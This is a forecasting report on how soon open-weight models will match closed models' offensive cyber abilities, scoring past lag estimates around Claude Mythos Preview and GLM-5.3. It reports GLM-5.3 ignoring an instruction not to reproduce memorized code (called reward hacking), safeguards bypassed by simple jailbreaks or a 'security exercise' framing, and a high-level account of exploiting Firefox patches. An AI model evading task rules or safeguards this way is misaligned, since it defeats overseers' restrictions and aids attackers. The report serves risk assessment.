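A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the true success rates are probably above 75%.

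Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes how the models broke in. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical in cybersecurity, in particular the condition that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target.

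The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login credentials. The network had automated controls but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in.

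Zero Energy has no defenders, and other tests suggest that this matters. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on evading detection, the one skill Zero Energy doesn't test, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that Astra's attacks failed against fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI reports that experts working with the model broke into hardened browsers. An open-weight model could therefore solve Zero Energy and still fall short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

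AISI switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards for the test. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the public can do with Astra, but they are suitable for forecasting when open-weight models will catch up, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards too.

### A forecast for Zero Energy

The forecast below is this report's own calculation, not AISI's. It estimates when anyone will be able to download a model that solves Zero Energy in at least five of ten runs under the conditions AISI used for the Astra models.

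GPT-6 Astra is the first closed model known to have crossed that threshold. Axios dates its release to 3 September 2026. Counting from AISI's announcement instead of the release would make every forecast date 89 days later.

The true crossing could have been earlier, because AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on the range. OpenAI's launch results make an earlier crossing by Anthropic less likely. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 42.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. Thesis9 notes AISI's view that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If the threshold allowed for that, the starting date could move back to late June.

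Adding past cyber lags to 3 September gives these dates:

| Past lag | Months | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, first completion of The Last Ones | 3.6 | 23 December 2026 |
| GLM-5.2, short tasks | 4 | Early January 2027 |
| Kimi K3, average progress on The Last Ones | 5.7 | Late February 2027 |
| GLM-5.2, average progress on The Last Ones | Just under 7 | Late March 2027 |
| GLM-5.3, Cyber ECI | 6–7 | Early March to early April 2027 |
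| Open-weight models of 2025, upper end of AISI's estimate | 10 | Early July 2027 |

Zero Energy is a cyber range, so the lags measured on cyber ranges deserve the most weight. Together with the Cyber ECI lag, they suggest a catch-up date between late February and early April 2027. Including the short-task lag and the long lags of 2025 widens the forecast to between January and July 2027.

These dates all assume that open-weight developers match Astra as quickly as they matched earlier models. AISI warns against assuming this for the April 2026 jumps, and the same caution applies to Astra. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber skills. If Astra made a jump of the same size and open-weight developers keep to their own trend, the lag will be about seven months longer, and the central dates will fall between late September and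 early November 2027.

No open-weight model has a published Zero Energy score, so the trend-line method can't show which case applies. The calculation below gives the two cases equal weight. In the first, the chance that the gap has closed is 10% after 4 months, 50% after 6.5 months and 90% after 10 months. In the second, it reaches each of those percentages seven months later. The last column also takes into account an 80% chance that somebody releases the weights.

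| By | Usual lag | Seven months longer | Equal mix | Including chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2027 | 10% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Mid-March 2027 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Early July 2027 | 90% | 5% | 48% | 38% |
| Mid-October 2027 | 99% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Early February 2028 | 100% | 90% | 95% | 76% |

If somebody releases the weights, the 80% range runs from late January 2027 to January 2028. After accounting for the chance that nobody does, the probability of a catch-up passes one half around September 2027, a year after Astra's release. Adding only the usual lag to Astra's release date would have given mid-March 2027. The judgements about jumps and releases move the forecast by about six months, which is more than the difference between most of the published lags.

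Current open-weight models very probably can't pass Zero Energy. GLM-5.3 was level with closed models released in the first months of 2026, and even Sol, released in June, failed every run. Unless somebody tests each new open-weight model on Zero Energy, the gap could close without anyone noticing. AISI expects to test other developers' models, and plans a new version of the range with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. A result on the new version would not settle this forecast unless AISI also retested Astra on it.

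### Whether anyone will release the weights

The 80% is a judgement. Counting past open-weight models can't produce an estimate, because they were all released by definition, so the release rate would be 100%. The leading developers' recent behaviour is better evidence.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days after British and American government testers reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed reports that the custom licence lets others run the model on their own machines. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, releasing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but it then used the permissive MIT licence. Z.ai also has a reason to keep releasing weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that it argues open-source developers and small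 security teams should have advanced cyber-defence tools, rather than a few closed providers controlling them.

However, neither model was close to Astra in capability. A developer that would release GLM-5.3 after two weeks of tests might still withhold a model that can break into a well-built network without help.

A capability becomes openly available once a single developer releases the weights of a model that has it. If *k* developers reach the threshold and each independently releases its weights with probability *q*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With three developers and *q* at 50%, that is 87.5%. The independence assumption may not hold, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and a single decision in Beijing could stop them all. A 20% chance of such a decision would lower the probability of a release from 87.5% to 70%.

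The chance of release should also rise with time, since more developers reach a fixed level each year and the cost of reaching it falls. Using 80% for every date therefore probably makes the early probabilities slightly too high and the late ones too low. Readers who prefer another constant figure can multiply the "equal mix" column by it. At 50%, for example, the chance by early July 2027 falls from 38% to 24%.

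### What could make the forecast wrong

The largest uncertainty is how much Astra improved on Sol. OpenAI tested exploit writing on flaws from June to August 2026, which are less likely to have been in the training data, and Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39%. On the older ExploitBench they scored 78.5% and 100%, which looks like a much smaller improvement partly because no model can score more than 100%. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of AISI, wrote that the institute had expected models to take much longer to beat Zero Energy, the range it built.

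OpenAI's restrictions on Astra may also slow developers who rely on distillation. At launch, the general version refused advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and OpenAI reserves more permissive versions for approved users. But developers can teach models hacking through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require Astra's outputs.

The required success rate can change both the date when a closed model crosses the threshold and the date when an open one does. A forecast that accepts one success in ten runs, like Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones, gives 23 December 2026 for Zero Energy, about three weeks after AISI's announcement. Requiring success in half of all runs would exclude a result like K3's and can also make the closed model's crossing date later. Mythos Preview succeeded in fewer than half of its runs in AISI's first test on The Last Ones. A newer version passed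 50% in results AISI published on 13 May, which are covered in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). A 50% threshold would therefore put the closed crossing up to five weeks after the first completion. It wouldn't delay the date for Astra, whose first published result was 11 out of 11.

Theft would bypass the lag. Somebody who stole Astra's weights would have its abilities at once, and so would everyone else if the thief posted them online. The forecast can include this possibility with *s*, the chance of a public leak by a given date. If leaks and ordinary open-weight releases are independent, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *s*). With an illustrative *s* of 2%, the chance rises from 4% to 6% for early January, but only from 38% to 39% for early July. A leak adds most to the combined chance at dates when an ordinary release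 is least likely. If the thief kept the weights private, the forecast would still be correct, but one attacker would already have the capability.

New policies could change both the lag and the chance of release, *r*. A ban on publishing weights above some level of ability would lower *r* immediately, while tighter controls on chip exports would gradually lengthen the lag as developers' existing hardware aged. Mandatory testing before release would delay models by weeks or months but not prevent their release. Forecasters should record which rules are in force when they make a forecast and recalculate when those rules change, instead of widening the range to cover every possible law.

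## Checking forecasts against one case: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Nobody can score the Zero Energy forecast yet, but the outcome of an earlier case is mostly known. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with a new level of hacking ability. About five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers the same kind of model. In between, several people said how far behind open-weight models were, or published lags that imply a date for catching up.

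### What people expected

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected organisations could use it for defence through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. They report that Glasswing's partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

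The programme was meant to provide a head start because Anthropic expected the ability to spread. Anthropic warned in its announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*), but this warning can't be scored as a forecast because it has no date.

A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Axios paraphrased the remark and placed it ten weeks before the launch of Kimi K3, so he made it in early May. Amodei was describing the gap between the two countries at the time, and the paraphrase contains no reference to open weights or Mythos Preview. If his range is read as a forecast for Mythos Preview,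 it runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 April 2027.

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind dates from the same weeks, and it was also a measurement, in this case of general ability. Eight months from 7 April is 7 December 2026. The same lag gives February 2027 only if the count starts later, such as on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. That start is hard to defend, because the public had a comparable model by 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest short tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. Counting eight months from the release of GPT-5.5 gives 23 December 2026.

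Two other published measurements imply very different dates. In July AISI put the lag on cyber skills at four to seven months, which would put a match between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Epoch AI had estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Most of that lead came from tests of exploit building and from AISI's cyber ranges, according to jc-aiwiki (2026), a wiki that summarises AI research. If open-weight developers had kept to their own trend, they would have needed those seven months on top of the usual four to seven, and would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

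### The prediction for 3 December

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, gave the most precise date. Around June 2026, he predicted in the full title of *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) that "A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026".

The backward-looking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. He fitted a straight line to it and extended the line until the lag reached zero. He therefore forecast that the best open-weight model would match the best closed model on this one index of general ability on 3 December 2026. The forecast did not involve cyber skills or Mythos Preview.

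Dborin also gave the best argument against his December date. He repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had measured, and the average lag stayed almost flat throughout the period, at just under five months. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. He concluded that the same data could support either the December date or a permanent lag of five months.

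The December date looked plausible in August, when GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the index and the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But on 3 December, when the falling line predicted no lag, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on a related index from the same company. The flat line's forecast of five months was closer, though too high.

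### How GLM-5.3 came out

GLM-5.2, whose weights came out on 16 June, was soon found to be far behind Mythos Preview on CAISI's exploit test. Some people had thought the gap was closed, which would have meant a lag of 2.3 months. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), a news story based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, cited researchers who found GLM-5.2 level with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. The security company Semgrep also said that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 on some of its tests. But finding a flaw is a different skill from building a working attack on it, and Mythos Preview had been unusual for its ability to build attacks.

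Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

Z.ai seems to have been surprised by part of this. It had trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, but its model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as training grew, and that the largest gains were in exploitation. If the developer didn't foresee this two months after its previous model, outside forecasters had little chance of doing so.

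Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 between 28 August, two weeks after its announcement, and 6 September, by which time they were on Hugging Face. That is 4.7 to 5.0 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and 4.2 to 4.5 months after GPT-5.5, which ordinary companies could use. Both lags include the two or three weeks that Z.ai held the weights back out of caution.

All of these lags assume that GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview.

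### Whether GLM-5.3 reached the same level

Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 has the same kind of abilities as Claude Mythos Preview, if not necessarily to the same degree. In their analysis of 29 September, they describe it as having strong abilities to build complete exploits without help, "like Claude Mythos Preview", and say the models Anthropic had expected "have now arrived". Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because GLM-5.3 competes with its products and the arrival of a dangerous open-weight model supports its decision to restrict its own. Its account therefore needs checking against results from testers with other interests.

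*CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Cyber Capabilities*, published on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI is part of the American government, so it isn't disinterested, but it had no obvious reason to overstate a Chinese model's capabilities. The ranking alone doesn't establish how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview.

The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and published the results on 30 October. It perhaps has the least at stake, since it was comparing other countries' models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details.

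In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. On 32 of the 41 tasks, the logs contained no call to the tool that grades exploits, so any attack the model had written went unscored. The testers then changed three settings at once, all affecting how the test software handled the model's reasoning, such as whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step. With the new settings, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every task and averaged 8.34 points. A forecaster who relied on the first run would have concluded that Z.ai's newest model was worse at hacking than its predecessor.

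CAISI and Z.ai also ran ExploitBench. The percentages below are shares of the maximum score.

| Tester | Scoring | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August 2026 | Three attempts, combined | 54.4% | 24.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Best of three attempts | About 61% | – | – |
| Japan's institute, October 2026 | One attempt | 52.1% | 21.0% | Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
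| CAISI, July 2026 | Probably one attempt | – | 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2%; Opus 4.8: 38.1% |

CAISI's 61% for GLM-5.3 counts the best of three attempts, which raises the score, while its 57.2% for Mythos Preview probably reflects single attempts. CAISI's July score for GLM-5.2 is nearly the same as the Japanese single-attempt score, which suggests that CAISI was scoring single attempts that month. The fairer comparison is then between GLM-5.3's single-attempt score of 52.1% and Mythos Preview's 57.2%. That five-point gap is about as large as the difference between the two testers' scores for Opus 4.8, so GLM-5.3 was either level with Mythos Preview on this test or slightly behind. It was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored 40.7% in July.

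Complete exploits matter more than partial credit. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the highest grade on eight of the 41 flaws, and on seven of those it could run arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 reached that grade on none and Opus 4.8 on one. In CAISI's July tests, Kimi K3 completed no exploits, while the best closed models completed about 20. GLM-5.3 could therefore write complete exploits, the ability that set Mythos Preview apart, but it did so less reliably than the best closed models of the summer.

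Z.ai's other cyber results are mixed. GLM-5.3 ranks first on CyberGym with 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. But Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks only once, so each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and a 0.7-point lead is too small to show that GLM-5.3 is better. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks in six hours, about half as many as Mythos 5 (247), but more than Opus 4.8 (120) and GLM-5.2 (39). Z.ai sells GLM-5.3, so it had good reason to publish the CyberGym result, but it also published the less favorable ExploitGym result.

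The ExploitGym comparison with Kimi K3, which solved 70 tasks, favors GLM-5.3. Z.ai gave both models six hours, adjusted for their normal output speeds of 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much.

### Irregular's tests and the rule-breaking

The evidence against a full match comes mainly from Irregular, an AI security company that ran GLM-5.3 on the 13 multi-stage scenarios of its CyScenarioBench. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one compromised program to internal systems, coordinated work across several machines, and repaired its own scripts. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model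 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

A rough calculation shows that it trailed Mythos Preview too. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on this benchmark. GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the 13 scenarios, so even if it had succeeded in every run of the other three, its overall rate would be 3/13, or 23%. The real rate was probably much lower. (This assumes that Irregular used the same scenarios for both models and gave each scenario equal weight.)

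Irregular compares GLM-5.3's progress on these scenarios to a pattern it first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. If GPT-5.2 is the right match, GLM-5.3 was eight and a half months behind on this kind of attack. That is an upper estimate, because the pattern began with GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.3 may match a later closed model.

Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws came from memorized code. The testers had planted vulnerabilities in open-source code, and the model had often memorized the original, which makes a planted change easier to spot. Memorized code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, though in some of them it only confirmed what the model had already found. Closed models also use memorized code, so this doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models, but it makes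 all the models' scores higher on familiar code than on code they have never seen.

In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so word for word and reached correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected answer by evading a rule that the task depends on. The behaviour has a fairly narrow effect on estimates of the lag, since a tester who checks only the final answer would give GLM-5.3 too much credit. It may matter more to companies that use the model for defence, because they would be giving a capable hacking agent access to their systems and relying on it to obey restrictions.

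Epoch AI's Cyber ECI also leaves it unclear whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. Barry's lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview if counted back from the release of its weights, but possibly level with Mythos Preview if counted back from mid-October.

GLM-5.3 seems to have crossed the threshold that Anthropic described in April, which was building complete exploits without human help. It had not matched Mythos Preview in every area, and it was clearly weaker on long attacks. A forecast that an open-weight model would cross the threshold came true by 6 September at the latest, but a forecast that one would match Mythos Preview in every area had not come true when GLM-5.3 was released.

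### Safeguards on the released model

Z.ai published the model with some precautions. Baptista and Chen reported that the company described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The finding comes from a competitor, but other groups' experience supports it. Irregular met no refusals, and neither did Epoch AI during weeks of attacks on a real browser, even when it used Z.ai's own service. Epoch AI had described its work as a security exercise, but any attacker could give the same description.

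Better safeguards might at least have slowed attackers who don't know how to train refusals away.

### A test on Firefox

Epoch AI's experiment is the best evidence so far of GLM-5.3's ability to attack a real product. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench run Chrome's JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks on complete versions of Firefox in a closed, offline environment.

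They exploited what security researchers call the patch gap. Firefox is open source, so when its developers repair a flaw, the repair can become public before the update reaches users. In the meantime, an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take a skilled person a long time.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each time, it built a web page that could read a file on the visitor's computer and send it away once the visitor opened the page, with no further action needed. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

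Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues designed the setup to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money, but they spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including early trials and building a realistic environment. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore pay more than $1,000, which is the price of another attack once the setup works, and would still have to get victims to visit the page.

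Six successes out of six is also weaker evidence than it appears. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get around Firefox's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in its 27 October release, after Epoch AI reported it, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better prompting or a stronger model.

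The experiment doesn't measure the time lag between GLM-5.3 and closed models, because Epoch AI didn't run older closed models on the same versions of Firefox. It does suggest that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks outside a benchmark. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can also learn from Windows patches, even though Windows source code isn't public. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same. The experiment also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the model started from flaws that others had already found and fixed.

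In April, Chmura expected that Mythos-class models would shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase. The Firefox experiment supports the first expectation, but it doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster in practice.

### The October disclosures

In late October 2026, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert cites flaws in GitLab, a code-hosting service, a flaw called PHP2Shell, and a *Wall Street Journal* report that cyber first responders were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

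Only the timing suggests that GLM-5.3 was responsible for October's incidents. The disclosures are weak evidence, because a disclosure means that somebody found and reported a flaw, often with a fix, and a programme like Glasswing should produce thousands of them. The Binance theft is also weak evidence, since hackers were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before these models existed. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's institute mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines. That shows that criminals have begun to use such models, but it doesn't connect GLM-5.3 with any of the October incidents.

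### Lambert's argument and partial retreat

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and thinks open models help to balance attack and defence, had argued a few weeks earlier that commentators exaggerated in April when they said Mythos Preview would cause a disaster if criminals got hold of it. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold of capability they feared "by all measures", and that little had visibly changed even though its weights had been public for more than a month. He concluded that even if Mythos Preview's weights had been accidentally released in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk.

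There are several problems with this. GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview on every measure, and it was well behind on multi-stage attacks. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice and report the damage.

The most serious problem is that September isn't comparable to April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If there was little harm in September, that head start may be the reason, so we still wouldn't know what would have happened if attackers and defenders had received the model on the same day.

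On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He still doubted the word "disaster". He noted that the Firefox attack is only one step in an operation, because someone still has to set up the page and get people to visit it.

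Lambert is right that the alarming predictions should be possible to prove wrong. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells closed models. Neither Brockman's warning nor the talk of disaster specified a date or an amount of damage, so both sides can claim that the events of autumn 2026 confirmed their view. The forecasts about capability are easier to check.

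### Scoring the forecasts

The scores depend on which model counts as matching Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is the natural choice if the threshold is building complete exploits without help. For a stricter standard, the next candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, 6.9 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Ament and colleagues noted early benchmark results suggesting that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, but they don't establish that it matched Mythos Preview.

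| Basis of the forecast | Implied date | If GLM-5.3 counts (28 August to 6 September) | If only Kimi K3.1 Pro counts (4 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber lag, 4–7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 | Correct | Correct, by three days |
| Amodei, 6–12 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 April 2027 | At least a month too late | Correct |
| CAISI's general lag, 8 months | 7 December 2026 | Three months too late | One month too late |
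| The same lag, counted from June | 9 February 2027 | Five months too late | Three months too late |
| AISI's lag plus Epoch AI's seven-month jump | March to June 2027 | At least six months too late | At least four months too late |

If neither model counts, the gap was still open in early December, eight months after the announcement. AISI's range would then have been too short, and Amodei's would not yet have ended.

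Dborin's date isn't in the table because it answered a different question. On its own terms it was wrong.

AISI's lag gave the best forecast, and it was the only published lag that compared open-weight and closed models on cyber skills. It also had the advantage of being published in July, when three of the five months had already passed. Amodei and CAISI gave their figures in early May, and neither offered them as forecasts for Mythos Preview, so it would be unfair to rank their judgement by this table.

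This case is more useful for comparing the two methods of forecasting a jump. The Zero Energy forecast gave equal weight to the usual lag and to a lag seven months longer. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, the gap closed within five months. That had roughly a one-in-four chance under the usual lag and almost none under the longer one, so the result favours the usual lag. If only Kimi K3.1 Pro counts, the gap closed in 6.9 months, which also favours the usual lag because it is close to that lag's median and far too early for the longer one. One jump is weak evidence, and building exploits is a skill that developers can train with automatic feedback. Still, it is a reason to give the usual lag more than half the weight for Astra, which would bring the median date forward from September 2027. The longer lag has better support on multi-stage attacks, the kind Zero Energy tests, because GLM-5.3 was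 still well short of Mythos Preview on them.

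## What a forecast date can and cannot decide

The Zero Energy forecast gives a 50% chance that a model able to solve the range will be available to download by around September 2027, or somewhat earlier if the usual lag deserves more weight. Few people should plan around that date, because defenders need an earlier one and some of the decisions people want to base on the forecast require information that no capability forecast contains.

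### Deadlines for defenders

Suppose a hospital wants to replace old software before attackers can download such a model. Finishing a month sooner costs it an amount *c* in overtime and disruption. Each month in which attackers have the model and the old software still runs costs it *h* in expected damage. Putting off the deadline *D* by a month saves *c* and adds *h* × *P*(*D*), where *P*(*D*) is the forecast chance that the model is out by then. The two balance when

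*P*(*D*) = *c*/*h*

If a month of exposure is ten times as bad as a month of haste, the hospital should finish by the date when the forecast probability reaches 10%. For Zero Energy, that date is early February 2027, seven months before the median. If exposure is fifty times as bad, the date is mid-December 2026, so in practice the hospital should start immediately.

The judgements that forecasters disagree about most hardly move the 10% date. Giving the usual lag two-thirds of the weight instead of half brings the median forward from September to July, but the 10% date only to late January. Lowering the chance of release from 80% to 50% moves the 10% date to early March. The 10% date depends mainly on how short a lag can be, and three lags on one cyber range are too few to establish that. The hospital also has to estimate *h* for itself, since the forecast doesn't cover which systems attackers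 will choose or what they will do there.

Many precautions don't depend on a forecast date. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. Both help against attackers who have no AI model. The forecast is more useful for expensive, one-off choices, such as whether to replace a system this year or next. It doesn't help against attacks that are already possible. For example, GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied on users not yet having received a fix, and the remedy is faster updates.

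### What closed developers may do once others have caught up

A closed developer that restricts a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, wants to know how much time the restriction will gain. Once an open-weight model with the same ability is released, the restriction stops fewer attackers but still hinders defenders. Three developers have described how such a release could affect their own safeguards: OpenAI in its April 2025 framework, Google in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Anthropic in its July 2026 policy.

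| Framework | Operative words | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | No meaningful increase in overall risk; public acknowledgement; safeguards still stronger than the other developer's |
| Google | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | An internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic | Its risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" | A published comparison with competitors; approval by the board and by a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

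OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast that it will happen soon is not enough. In cybersecurity, the condition for High may already be met. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, the month it began treating its models as High.

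OpenAI can easily keep its promise to stay more protective than an open-weight rival, because almost any working classifier is better than safeguards that users can remove. The condition about overall risk is the one that could stop OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading from the time, welcomed the clause and its promise to share evidence, but did not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the other developer. OpenAI was still applying this framework when it released Astra, with stronger safeguards than before. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may not survive.

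Google's framework is looser because it doesn't require Google to announce that it has relied on another developer's model, or to remain more protective than that developer. It also applies the same reasoning to theft, so Google may protect its weights less strictly if the model's abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". For models that speed up AI research, though, the framework doesn't list other developers' models among the reasons to accept the risk of deployment.

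Anthropic has the most demanding procedure. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must also publish what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from models others have released. It expects to keep its existing protections against biological misuse whatever other companies do. Under the policy as written, an open-weight model that crossed the same threshold would not be a reason to drop them.

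One of Anthropic's commitments does depend on a forecast. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A forecast of 12 months would leave room for a long delay, and a forecast of two months would leave almost none. (The nearest competitor would probably be another closed developer, so the open-weight lag sets only an outer limit.)

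Karnofsky's personal account of the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that earlier versions also allowed the company to revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, prefers honesty about such limits to promises a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

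That worry applies to all three texts. A closed model is easier to use than a downloaded one, so relaxing its safeguards would give the ability to people who could not have run the open-weight model. Whether to relax them also depends on what counts as catching up. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, but it was well behind on long attacks. A developer that relaxed every cyber safeguard because of the exploit result would have done so too early.

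### Testing, release rules and export controls

Governments can use a forecast to decide when to have a test and its staff ready, but a forecast with error bars of several months is too imprecise for choosing the week to run the test. They still need advance notice from the developer to schedule it. With Kimi K3, testers had less than two weeks before the weights came out.

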